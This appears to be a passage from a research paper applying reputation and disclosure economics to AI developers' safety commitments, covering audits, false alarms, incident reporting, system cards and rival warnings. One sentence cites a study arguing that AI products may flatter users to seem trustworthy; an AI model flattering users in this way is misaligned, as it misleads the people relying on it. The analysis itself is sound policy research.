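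### What a patient developer can still count on

Two earlier papers studied how much a reputation is worth when outsiders also learn about a player's type from exogenous signals. *Reputation and exogenous private learning* (Wiseman, 2009) showed that if the signals are noisy enough, a patient opportunistic player gets more than its minmax payoff in any equilibrium, even though the signals would eventually reveal its type completely. The minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to, which is zero in the waiver case. *Reputation in the presence of noisy exogenous learning* (Hu, 2014) extended this result to a wider class of games and gave a formula for the guaranteed payoff.

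In both papers the game never ends and the two sides move at the same time, so a developer would have to decide whether to refuse before knowing if anyone was asking. An example in the working-paper version, Hu (2013), shows how the guarantee arises. If a developer always refuses, its reputation jumps each time a party asks and gets a refusal it did not expect. Without signals, this can happen only a limited number of times, because the reputation cannot exceed 100%. With signals, the reputation falls again between requests until another party asks, and this cycle can repeat forever. How often it repeats depends on how fast the audience learns compared with the size of the jump. In the long run, the share of periods with a request is at most D / log((k + c)/k).

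The payoffs in Hu's example match the waiver case if a quiet period is worth 2 and a waiver is worth 1. With the accounts from former employees, where D is 0.081, parties would ask in at most 12% of periods. A very patient developer would therefore earn at least 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 1, or about 1.65 per period, compared with 2 if nobody ever asked. Wiseman's formula, which Hu restates for comparison, guarantees only about 0.25. If the accounts came from 70% of opportunistic developers and 30% of committed ones, Hu's guarantee would fall to about 0.53 and Wiseman's would fall below zero. A guarantee below zero is uninformative because the developer can always get zero by yielding.

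Hu's formula also separates the loss from starting with a poor reputation from the loss that occurs as others learn the developer's motives. A developer with a 1% reputation has to refuse many requests before anyone believes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers its guarantee from 1.65 to about 1.45, and the difference disappears as the developer becomes more patient. The loss from learning remains even then, because the signals keep coming. Dilmé and Kolb's finite threshold for perfectly patient developers has the same cause.

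Guarantees of this kind are only minimum payoffs, so they cannot show when deterrence fails. A developer guaranteed 1.65 may earn 2. Dilmé and Kolb find that the player in their finite game gets the full value of a quiet period in almost every period, under the same limit on D at which Hu's guarantee for a very patient player becomes positive. Their result is more precise but relies on a known last period, while Hu's holds in every equilibrium of an endless game. For AI developers, whose horizon is uncertain, the two results together suggest that weak evidence about motives leaves most of the value of a reputation in place.

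### Motivating a developer and identifying its type

The signals weaken the incentive, but they also help outsiders tell committed developers from opportunistic ones. In the earlier example, 100 developers with a reputation of 20% face a request in the second-to-last period. Without signals, 60 of them yield and 40 refuse. Of the 40 that refuse, 20 are committed and 20 are opportunistic, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

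With a noise of 1.5, 65 developers yield, so five more promises are broken than without signals. But the 35 that refuse now have different reputations. After the signal, 16 committed developers and 8 opportunistic ones have reputations above 50%, while 4 committed and 7 opportunistic ones are below it. A customer who buys only from developers above 50% has a two-in-three chance of choosing a committed one, compared with an even chance when choosing among the developers that refuse without signals.

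A regulator could use the same information. If it sent inspectors to every developer below 50% before the last period, it would reach 72 of the 80 opportunistic developers, along with 4 committed ones. Without signals it would reach only the 60 that had already yielded. Whether the 16 extra inspections, 12 of them at opportunistic developers, are worth the five extra broken promises depends on how much harm a broken promise does in each period, and on whether inspections prevent it. (The comparison leaves out that the threat of inspection would itself make a low reputation more costly, and so give developers another reason to refuse.)

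The signals separate the types much further over a longer period. After ten quiet periods with a noise of 1.5, an opportunistic developer's reputation typically falls from 10% to about 1%, while a committed developer's rises from 10% to about 50%. Without signals, both would still be at 10%. The committed developer also benefits from the signals, since it would otherwise have the same reputation as every developer that imitates it.

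The chain-store game leaves out these benefits because its only outsiders are the parties that want a waiver, and they use the information to find developers that will give in. Dilmé and Kolb confirm that when signals prevent full deterrence, the parties gain and the opportunistic incumbent loses. In the waiver case, each waiver lowers the combined payoff of the developer and the party by 1 compared with a quiet period, and each refused request lowers it by 4. These figures do not include the public. In the original story, shoppers may benefit when deterrence fails, because their town gets a second shop. But when a developer waives a safeguard, the public bears some of the risk. The model therefore cannot show whether the signals are good or bad for society.

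Political scientists have studied the same two purposes in elections, which give politicians a reason to behave well and let voters keep the good ones. Besley and Smart (2007), in *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, call these purposes disciplining and sorting, and say greater transparency can affect both. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, show that the two can conflict. Stronger incentives for effort may make it harder for voters to learn what a politician is like, and voters can end up worse off. The conflict is extreme in the waiver game, because both types of developer behave identically while full deterrence lasts, and only signals from elsewhere can distinguish them.

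Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2014), in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, conclude that it is far from obvious whether more information makes voters better or worse off. Politicians respond to what voters know, which can lead to worse policies or leave voters with less information when they vote. Ratings of workers can both motivate the workers and inform the people who use the ratings. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, find that the rating that gets the most effort from a worker combines past observations of different kinds and ages. Anyone designing a rating for developers would likewise have to decide how to weigh motivating them against informing their customers.

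Dilmé and Kolb's result therefore supports keeping developers' motives secret only in some cases. Secrecy preserves an opportunistic developer's incentive only while the developer has enough to gain from being trusted in the future. Near the end of that period, it will break a promise that requires a large sacrifice whatever outsiders believe, and outsiders who have learned nothing about its type will not expect this. The case for secrecy is stronger for a promise that comes due often over a long period and requires a large sacrifice each time, because signals about motives can then do the most damage to an incentive that would otherwise have worked. The case is weakest for a promise that a developer will have to keep once, at great sacrifice, when it no longer needs anyone's trust. An opportunistic developer has no reason to keep that promise even if its motives are secret, so outsiders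 lose nothing by learning them and may do so early enough to act.

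## When does information about a developer's conduct strengthen its incentive?

In the waiver game, every party sees each refusal and concession, so a developer's conduct affects its reputation without anyone disclosing it. But outsiders can't see most safety work, and a developer that skips it loses no trust if they never find out. An audit, an incident report or a leak may then be the only thing that gives an opportunistic developer a reason to do the work.

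### A promise kept out of sight

Suppose that in each period the developer privately keeps or breaks its promise, while the audience decides whether to trust it, for example by buying its models. Keeping the promise lowers the developer's payoff by 1, and being trusted raises it by 1.5. These figures are invented, but *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) uses a game with the same structure to model a firm whose customers cannot see its effort.

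| Developer's payoff | Audience trusts it | Audience does not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 0.5 | −1 |
| Breaks its promise | 1.5 | 0 |

The audience gains 1 from trusting a developer that keeps its promise and loses 1 from trusting one that breaks it. The audience therefore trusts the developer if it thinks the developer is at least 50% likely to keep its promise.

Breaking the promise always saves the developer 1 today. Suppose that the game has no fixed end and that the audience withdraws its trust for good if it learns of a broken promise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer that always keeps its promise earns 0.5 a period, worth 5 in total. If it breaks the promise, it risks losing everything from the next period on, which is worth 4.5 today. It therefore keeps the promise if the probability of detection, p, is at least 1/4.5, or 22%. For any discount factor δ, the condition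 is

p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ.

With a discount factor of two-thirds, the developer keeps its promise only if a breach is certain to be detected. With a discount factor of 0.5, it breaks its promise even then, because all the trust it could lose is worth only 0.5 today, which is less than it gains from the breach.

Detection must also be more likely when a developer saves more by breaking a promise. If breaking it saved 4 and trust still earned the developer a net 0.5 a period, the developer would keep the promise only if detection was at least 89% likely. If breaking it saved more than 4.5, no audit could make the developer keep it. A promise to hold back a finished model may well be of this kind.

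Late detection deters less. To deter a single broken promise, detection would have to be at least 34% likely if it came five periods later, and at least 57% likely if it came ten periods later. The required probabilities could be higher, because a developer that already expects to be exposed has less reason to keep its next promise. The oldest incident that OpenAI published in September 2026 was about eleven months old.

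### What false alarms cost

Suppose that a developer that keeps its promise fails an audit by mistake with probability f in each period and that, as before, one bad report ends trust for good. The condition becomes

p ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ + 3f,

so each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by three points. One of the three arises because a developer that keeps its promise now also risks a bad report. The other two arise because trust that may end by accident is worth less. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9.

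| False alarms per period | Average time until the first one | Value of trust to a developer that keeps its promise | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.0 | 22% |
| 5% | 20 periods | 3.4 | 37% |
| 10% | 10 periods | 2.6 | 52% |
| 20% | 5 periods | 1.8 | 82% |

With a false alarm rate above 26%, even an audit that caught every breach would not be enough.

The audience can reduce this loss by withdrawing its trust temporarily instead of permanently. Mailath gives a formula for the highest payoff a firm can then reach when everyone knows its motives. In the trust game, this formula implies that false alarms reduce the developer's payoff by f/(p − f) per period. If the audit catches 60% of breaches (p = 0.6) and gives false alarms 5% of the time (f = 0.05), the loss is about 0.09, so the developer earns 0.41 per period. If one bad report ended trust permanently, the developer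 would average only 0.34. If false alarms occur 20% of the time, the loss is 0.5, which equals the developer's entire gain from being trusted.

Even a lenient audience cannot avoid this loss entirely. It expects the developer to keep its promise, so it knows a bad report is probably a mistake. But if it ignored bad reports, the developer could break its promise without consequence.

### What imitation can secure

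So far, everyone has known that the developer is opportunistic, so trust is possible but not certain, as in the endless waiver game. Fudenberg and Levine (1992), in *Maintaining a Reputation When Strategies Are Imperfectly Observed*, showed that a small doubt about the developer's type rules out a lasting lack of trust if the developer is patient enough. The developer can always imitate the committed type, so in any equilibrium it must earn at least as much as it would by imitating.

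The argument is simplest if everyone learns afterwards whether the developer kept its promise. Suppose the developer's reputation starts at 20%, and the audience withholds trust only if it thinks the developer is less than 50% likely to keep its promise. If the audience withholds trust and the developer keeps its promise, the developer's reputation more than doubles, to above 40%. If this happens again, its reputation rises above 80%, and the audience then trusts it. A developer that always keeps its promise can therefore be refused trust at most twice. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) identifies this limit on refusals as the observation behind the original proof.

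With noisy audits, a surprise raises the reputation by less, and a false alarm can lower it again. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, present a version of the theorem that uses relative entropy, the measure of learning speed from the discussion of signals about motives. In the trust game, a developer with reputation φ is guaranteed an average payoff per period of at least

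0.5 − 1.5(1 − δ) × log(1/φ)/ε.

Here ε is the relative entropy between the distribution of reports when the promise is kept and the distribution the audience would expect if it thought the promise had a 50% chance of being kept. Better audits have a higher ε.

Suppose audits take place every quarter, a payoff a year from now is worth 90% of the same payoff today, and the developer starts with a reputation of 20%. If audits are always right, the developer is guaranteed a payoff of 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. The guarantee falls to 0.22 if a developer passes 90% of the time when it keeps its promise and 30% of the time when it breaks it. If those rates are 67% and 33%, the formula gives a negative number, so the developer is guaranteed nothing.

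Even that poor audit would guarantee 0.46 to a developer with a discount factor of 0.999 per quarter. If there were no doubt about the developer's type, the same audit could not support trust, because false alarms would cause a loss of 1 per period. Mailath and Samuelson make this point with the same pass rates. Doubt about the type matters most when audits are poor, but only for a developer far more patient than most companies.

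The guarantee also requires the audience to learn about conduct in periods when it does not trust the developer. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which the firm chooses its effort only after a customer buys. If nobody buys, customers learn nothing about its conduct, and the firm may never earn anything even though customers think it might be committed. An audit that takes place before anyone buys can help a distrusted developer prove itself.

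### Why a good record stops protecting the promise

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunistic player cannot permanently maintain a reputation for keeping promises if others see its conduct only through noisy reports, because they eventually learn that it is opportunistic. The result requires that any single report could follow either a kept or a broken promise, but that the pattern of reports over many periods would distinguish the two. It covers promises that the player would rather break if the game lasted only one period, as in the trust game.

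To see why, suppose the audience never learned whether the developer was committed or opportunistic. The evidence would then have to look the same for both types, so the audience would have to expect an opportunistic developer to keep its promises as reliably as a committed one. It would trust the developer whatever the latest audit showed. But an opportunistic developer that could count on that trust would break its promises, contradicting the audience's expectation.

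A developer with a very good reputation may be tempted to break its promise because a single breach would barely damage that reputation. Suppose the audience is 99% sure that a developer is committed and believes that an opportunistic one would always break its promise. If developers pass audits 90% of the time when they keep the promise and 30% of the time when they break it, the audience is still 93% sure after one failed audit. Repeated breaches would eventually produce enough failed audits to reveal that the developer is opportunistic. If the audience could observe conduct perfectly, a single breach would reveal it.

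Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, extended the result to a long-lived audience whose beliefs the player cannot observe. A regulator that supervises a developer for years without revealing its opinion fits this description better than a stream of customers.

The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine show that, for a given starting reputation, a developer that is patient enough is guaranteed nearly everything that trust is worth, while Cripps and colleagues show that its reputation eventually disappears if its patience is fixed. With quarterly audits and pass rates of 90% and 30%, Fudenberg and Levine's formula guarantees the developer 0.22 when its reputation is 20%, and nothing once its reputation falls below about 5.5%.

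The guarantee applies to the developer's average payoff calculated at the start, when distant periods count for little. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 25 years makes up only 7% of the total. A developer can therefore earn its guaranteed payoff and still later lose all incentive to keep its commitments. The public has no reason to discount this way, because a dangerous release in year 26 does as much harm as one in the first year.

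### How doubt can be renewed

The audience eventually learns the developer's type because the type never changes and the audience gets unlimited evidence about it. Incentives can last longer if the type sometimes changes or if the audience sees only part of the record.

*Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) studies a long-lived player that may be replaced without anyone noticing. Because the current player could always be a new and committed one, its reputation never falls to zero. The player is guaranteed a minimum payoff after any history, including a bad one. For this minimum to approach the full value of commitment, replacements must be rare, but not too rare compared with the player's patience. Playing the game very frequently is one way to meet this condition.

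In the trust game, the frequency of audits matters a lot. Suppose that new people take control of the developer about once every five years, that a fifth of new leadership teams are committed, and that the audit pass rates are again 90% and 30%. With quarterly audits, the formula guarantees nothing after a bad history. With monthly audits it guarantees about 0.06 a period, and with weekly audits about 0.38. The weekly figure is too optimistic because real audits a week apart would share much of their evidence, but it suggests that continuous monitoring can strengthen the incentive much more than occasional inspections.

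In the waiver game, turnover weakened the developer's incentive to keep commitments because it repaired a reputation that one concession would otherwise have destroyed. In this model, turnover can strengthen the incentive, because noisy reports would otherwise gradually erode the developer's reputation until it had nothing left to protect. The model requires the change to go unnoticed, so it fits a shift of power between factions inside a company better than the appointment of a new chief executive, which is usually public knowledge.

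Limiting the record can have a similar effect. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci 2011) models an agency that sees every signal about a seller but publishes only one of a limited number of ratings. Buyers cannot see the past signals, so they never become sure of the seller's type. With the right rating rules, a seller that might be committed can earn almost the full value of commitment after any history. If buyers had no doubt about the seller's type, hiding information could not raise its payoff above what it could already achieve. Ekmekci also constructs ratings that help almost all buyers at the seller's expense.

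Crudely limiting how much of a firm's record is public can weaken its incentive to behave well. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which customers see only a firm's most recent actions. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its visible record is clean, then immediately exploits its customers. If a public register of AI audits covered only the last five, a developer could do the same after five clean reports. In Ekmekci's rating system, by contrast, a low rating marks a period of punishment, so a seller with a high rating has a reason to keep up its effort.

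### When the audience has made up its mind

So far the type has been a developer's willingness to keep its promises. Outsiders may also doubt its ability to keep them, since making a model safe takes skill. Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (written in 1982, published in 1999) analyzes this kind of doubt. In the paper's model, neither the manager nor the employers know the manager's ability, and results depend on ability, effort and luck. Employers allow for the effort they expect when they judge ability from results, but the manager still works hard because employers would mistake the worse results of slacking for low ability.

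This incentive, which economists call career concerns, weakens as employers become surer of the manager's ability. Suppose that outsiders judge a developer by a yearly safety score, and that the variance of luck in each score equals the variance of their initial beliefs about the developer's skill. One extra point in the first year raises their estimate of its skill by half a point in the second year, a third of a point in the third, a quarter in the fourth, and so on. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, these gains total 1.56 points. The total is 0.53 for an extra point in the tenth year and 0.15 for one in the fiftieth.

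An open-ended relationship does not solve this problem, because each new score adds less information as the record grows. Holmström shows that effort can continue if ability changes over time, since old evidence then goes out of date. A developer's skill at controlling one generation of models may reveal little about its skill at controlling the next, so this incentive may last longer in AI than in an industry where technology changes slowly.

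Mailath and Samuelson describe a related model in which competent firms work hard to show that they are not inept. Again, a new firm may have taken over, so customers never become certain that a firm is competent, and a competent firm has to keep proving itself. It will do so only if the cost of effort is low enough.

In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a firm whose investment determines its quality over time, and find that the firm's incentive to invest depends on the kind of news customers receive. Customers occasionally see either a breakthrough that proves the firm's quality is high (good news) or, in the other version of the model, a breakdown that proves it is low (bad news).

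An AI developer's reputation can be expressed as the probability outsiders assign to its safeguards being high quality. A breakthrough, meaning news that proves they are, raises a reputation of 20% by 80 points but a reputation of 95% by only 5. A breakdown, meaning news that proves they are not, lowers those reputations by 20 and 95 points. The prospect of good news therefore gives distrusted developers the most reason to invest in safeguards, while the prospect of bad news gives trusted developers the most reason. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a firm that depends on good news invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high. A firm exposed only to bad news may invest when its reputation is high and stop when it is low, and it may never recover after a breakdown.

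Incident reports are mostly bad news. By themselves, they would give a trusted developer a reason to keep its commitments, but they would do little to motivate one that has already lost its reputation. Such a developer needs a way to show improvement, such as an independent test in which its safeguards withstand a serious attack.

### When watching conduct distorts it

Information about conduct can also give a developer a reason to do the wrong thing. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between observing an expert's actions and observing their consequences. An expert who is judged by actions may ignore useful private information and do what people would usually expect an able expert to do.

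For example, suppose 60% of new models are safe to release. Able safety teams always judge correctly whether a model is safe, while weaker teams are right 70% of the time. If every team follows its own tests, able teams hold back 40 models in 100 and weaker teams hold back 46, because weaker teams raise more false alarms than they miss dangerous models. If half of all teams are able, an outsider who sees only the decision should put the chance that a team is able at 47% if it holds back a model and 53% if it releases one.

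Weaker teams that care about their reputation then have a reason to release some models that failed their tests. They stop gaining from this once they hold back only 40 of every 100 models, which means ignoring 6 of every 46 warnings. At that point, outsiders have made the decisions worse without learning anything from them about a team's ability. If most models were dangerous, weaker teams would instead hold back too many.

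Outsiders could avoid this by judging whether each decision turned out to be right. A weaker team's warning is correct 61% of the time, so a team judged this way would do best to follow it. But nobody sees what harm an unreleased model would have done, so unless somebody tests such models independently, almost all the evidence about consequences comes from releases.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a more damaging case. A good mechanic wants to replace an engine only when the car needs it, while a bad one always replaces it. Customers can see past repairs but not whether they were necessary. A good mechanic may therefore refuse to replace a broken engine to avoid looking like a bad mechanic. Customers expect this, so they stay away. The temptation to refuse grows the more the mechanic cares about the future, and a very patient mechanic earns almost no profit.

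A developer might face the same problem if it gave hospitals or power companies access to a model with fewer safeguards to test their own defences. Suppose a responsible developer grants half of these requests and an irresponsible one grants them all. If outsiders initially think there is a 50% chance that the developer is responsible, and they see its decision but not its reasons, one approval lowers that probability to 33%. The responsible developer might then turn down a hospital that needs access, and hospitals might stop applying. Publishing approvals without evidence about whether they were justified would make this worse. Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided when the customers have long-term interests too, so a regulator or a large customer that deals with the developer for years may be able to prevent it.

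### What audits, incident reports, system cards and leaks reveal

No one has measured how much real disclosures reveal about a developer's conduct or type, so the ratings here are rough judgements.

| Disclosure | Information about conduct | Information about type | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with access to systems and staff | High | Medium | Covers a limited time and scope |
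| Audit of documents alone | Low to medium | Low | Depends on what the developer wrote down |
| Incident report | Medium | Low to medium | Luck, and differences in monitoring |
| System card | Low unless somebody checks it | Low | The developer writes it |
| Leak about tests or safeguards | High if genuine | Medium | Hard to verify |
| Leak about management's intentions | Low | High if genuine | The source's own motives |

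Audits with good access most closely resemble detection in the trust game, because a developer can improve its chance of a clean report by keeping its promise. But audits can only deter breaches that the auditors might find. Apollo Research's team will spend four months inside OpenAI, and it would be much less likely to find work that the company could put off until the team has left. Interviews with staff also reveal something about management's intentions, so even an audit of conduct gives some information about the developer's type.

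The number of incidents a developer reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Suppose a careful developer has an incident in 10% of periods and notices 90% of them, while a careless one has an incident in 20% of periods and notices 30%. The careful developer would report an incident in 9% of periods and the careless one in 6%. An audience that withdrew its trust after every report would therefore penalise good monitoring. Reports are more useful if they also say how the developer found the incident and what it changed afterwards, or if outsiders can detect incidents themselves, as they did with Australia's Medicare portal.

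A system card by itself does little to distinguish developers that keep their commitments from those that don't, because either can claim to have run a test. It is useful mostly because it lets others detect a false claim later. If the card names the test, the model version and the result, an auditor or a former employee can disprove a false claim. A general statement that the model was thoroughly tested gives them little to check.

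Leaks vary the most in their effect on incentives, because some reveal conduct and others, such as Tomek Korbak's account of OpenAI's intentions, mostly reveal motives. A leaked memo may reveal both. If it shows that managers considered skipping a promised test and then ran it, outsiders learn that the developer kept its promise, but also that it might not have.

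## What happens when the developer chooses what to disclose?

Developers decide what goes into their own system cards, so they may publish good news and hide the rest. Two economists argued in 1981 that this kind of hiding should fail because outsiders can draw conclusions from what is missing.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose five developers each measure how often their safeguards stop an attack, and their scores are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but cannot lie. Customers pay in proportion to the score they expect, and cannot tell silent developers apart.

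If nobody publishes, customers expect a score of 50%, so the developers with 70% and 90% do better by publishing. The other three average 30%, so the one with 50% publishes too. The remaining two average 20%, so the one with 30% also publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and customers now know that its score is 10%.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very bad news, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981) made the same argument independently in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

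If readers assumed the worst about any test missing from a system card, leaving one out would hurt a developer as much as publishing a terrible result, and governments would not need to make developers publish anything.

### Where the argument fails for AI safety

Customers must be able to check what a developer publishes. Otherwise the developer with a score of 10% can claim 90%, and customers learn nothing from the claim. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. Of these, 498 had a model card (a shorter document similar to a system card) and 376 had fields about safety. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings that nobody can show to be false, such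 as that a model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe the tests or how the model had failed them.

Customers must also know that the developer has a result to publish. Suppose only 50 of 100 developers have run the test, ten with each of the five scores. The other 50 have safeguards that also average 50%, and customers cannot tell who has run the test. Developers with 10% and 30% can then stay silent and pass for untested. Customers would expect 41% from a silent developer, the average for that group, so a developer with 30% gains 11 points by not publishing. If 90 of the 100 had run the test, only those with 10% would withhold their results, and customers would expect 24% from a silent developer.

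*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same problem with tests that are sometimes inconclusive. In that paper, a seller with a bad result stays silent and looks the same as one whose test gave no clear answer. An AI developer that hides a bad result may look as if it either never ran the test or got an unclear result, because outsiders rarely know which dangerous capabilities it has tested for or how clear the results were.

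The pressure to disclose also depends on customers noticing when a score is missing. Suppose that all five developers have run the test, but 60% of customers do not notice a missing score and assume it is average. Customers then value a silent developer at 38% on average, so the 10% and 30% developers both stay silent. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety-related keywords in its documentation. This is consistent with most users ignoring missing safety information, though keyword counts are a crude measure of disclosure.

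*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies competing for usage can do better by making their products seem trustworthy, or by having them flatter users, than by giving users information they can check.

Finally, publishing itself must do the developer little harm. If scores are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points would, every developer below 20% stays silent. Safety disclosures can do this kind of harm, since a detailed account of a weakness may help attackers or rivals. The Seoul commitments allow for both concerns, so every developer has a respectable reason for silence, whatever its results.

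A missing safety result is therefore only weak evidence that the developer got a bad one. It would be stronger evidence if developers had to list every test they ran, even without the results, because a developer with a bad score could no longer be mistaken for one that had not run the test.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

A government rule requiring developers to publish all their results may lead to less testing, because a developer that runs no test has nothing to publish.

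Suppose a developer's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. The developer earns 10 if customers know they are strong, 8 if nobody knows, and 0 if customers know they are weak. A little doubt reduces sales only slightly, but a proven flaw stops the release. The developer can test the safeguards for free, the result is always right, and customers cannot see whether the test has been run.

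If publication is voluntary, the developer will test. If customers assumed that a silent developer had not tested, it could test in secret, publish a good result and hide a bad one, and earn 9 on average instead of 8. Customers can predict this, so they take silence to mean a bad result. The developer then has to test and publish to sell anything, and it earns 5 on average.

When a duty to publish test results is enforced, the developer can no longer hide a bad result, so customers believe that a silent developer has not tested. The developer earns 8 by not testing and 5 by testing, so it does not test. The rule, though meant to inform customers, leaves them knowing less and the developer better off. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) identified this effect in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*.

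Voluntary publication does not guarantee testing if tests are expensive. Suppose the test in the example cost 2. If customers assumed that a silent developer had not tested, a secret test would no longer be worthwhile, so possibly no developer would test, and the customers' assumption would be correct. If customers instead assumed that silence meant a bad result, testing would still be worthwhile, and that assumption would also be correct because only developers with bad results would stay silent.

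*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) considers sellers whose costs of learning about their product differ and are hidden from buyers. A seller who finds bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one who found it too expensive to investigate. Shavell found that sellers who can choose what to disclose may investigate more than is good for society, since part of their gain is only a better price at someone else's expense. A duty to disclose reduces the incentive to investigate. However, less testing is a greater loss in the case of dangerous AI capabilities, because a test may prevent harm to people who never buy the product.

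Requiring developers to test as well as publish removes the problem, because they can no longer choose not to know how strong their safeguards are. The developer in the example earns 5 on average, and customers learn whether its safeguards are strong. But the rule must also specify how demanding the test is. If developers could choose a test that 80% of weak safeguards passed, a pass would raise the probability that the safeguards were strong from 50% to only 56%.

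### When does reporting an incident pay?

A developer faces a similar choice after an incident, except that the news is bad from the start. Suppose the developer loses 4 units of trust and sales if it reports the incident, 10 if it hides the incident and is later exposed, and nothing if the incident stays hidden. If the probability of exposure is p, the developer loses 10p on average by hiding the incident. It therefore reports only if 10p is at least 4, or exposure is at least 40% likely.

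The probability that an incident is exposed depends on how many people know about it. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is just over 40%. An incident that affects another organisation is even harder to hide, as OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed. Delayed exposure weakens the developer's incentive to report. If exposure would come five periods later and the discount factor is 0.9, it must be at least 68% likely for the developer to report.

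The table shows what happens to 100 incidents if their chances of exposure are spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Loss from reporting | Loss from exposure after hiding | Reported | Hidden and later exposed | Never known | Developer's average loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 8 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 |
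| 4 | 20 | 80 | 2 | 18 | 3.6 |

The last column measures the developer's incentive to prevent incidents. An audience that doubles the loss from reporting from 4 to 8 strengthens this incentive by half, but the number of reports falls from 60 to 20. Doubling the loss from exposure instead raises the number of reports to 80 and slightly strengthens the incentive. An audience that wants both honesty and safety should punish concealment much more harshly than self-reported incidents.

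Heavy punishment of honest reports also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose that a developer loses only 6 when somebody else exposes an incident it knew nothing about, because nobody can accuse it of a cover-up. Ignorance then costs it 3 per incident on average. If reporting costs 2, a developer that monitors its systems loses only 1.8, so monitoring pays. If reporting costs 8, it loses 4.8, and a developer that cared only about these losses would turn the monitoring off. (In reality it would also want to find incidents so that it could fix them.)

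An audience may find it hard to stay lenient towards developers that disclose problems. A customer who reads about a serious incident learns something about the developer's safeguards and may want to leave, even if all customers would be better off if they had all promised to stay. Regulators are better able to reward honesty, for instance through safe harbours or confidential reporting.

Better outside information makes concealment less attractive, but it does not always lead to more disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's beliefs closer to their own, on average. A developer that hides an incident therefore expects an auditor to undo part of the false impression, so it has less reason to hide if hiding is costly. But a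 developer with a fairly good result also expects the auditor to reduce any suspicion its silence creates, so it may stay silent if publishing is costly. Under some conditions, this leaves the audience worse off than with a weaker auditor.

### Why rivals distrust each other's warnings

Developers have particular reason to doubt a rival's report of a new danger, because the rival may want them to slow down whether or not the danger is real.

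*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the evidence they share.

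A calculation with invented numbers, not the paper's, illustrates why. Suppose a rival thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real. An honest laboratory would warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. If the rival is sure the laboratory is honest, a warning raises its estimate to 69%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory would issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, the same warning raises its estimate only to 30%. A rival that pauses when its estimate reaches 50% would therefore pause in the first case but not in the second.

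The paper also finds that even a compelling warning may fail, because each laboratory fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a risk threshold for acting. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. In the calculation above, a rival that paused only at 80% would carry on even after an honest warning.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. Sharing a test that the rival can repeat should therefore work better than sharing a conclusion. But a rival advanced enough to repeat the test may also have the most to lose by stopping.

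*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise predicts that even if both sides fully believed the warning from a limited disaster, the disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changed the payoffs, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for harm.

More information about a rival's conduct can weaken restraint at first, even if further information strengthens it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that choose when to stop developing a dangerous technology, and defines transparency as how quickly each can detect that the other has stopped. Faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, this can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops early. If detection becomes faster still, early stopping works again because a firm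 that continued would soon be found out. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that modestly improving transparency between rivals may not increase restraint.

### What users do with partial information

Unravelling depends on the audience using disclosed information well. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 330 people. Each participant made ten decisions in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and identifying fake hotel reviews. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned 30 coins.

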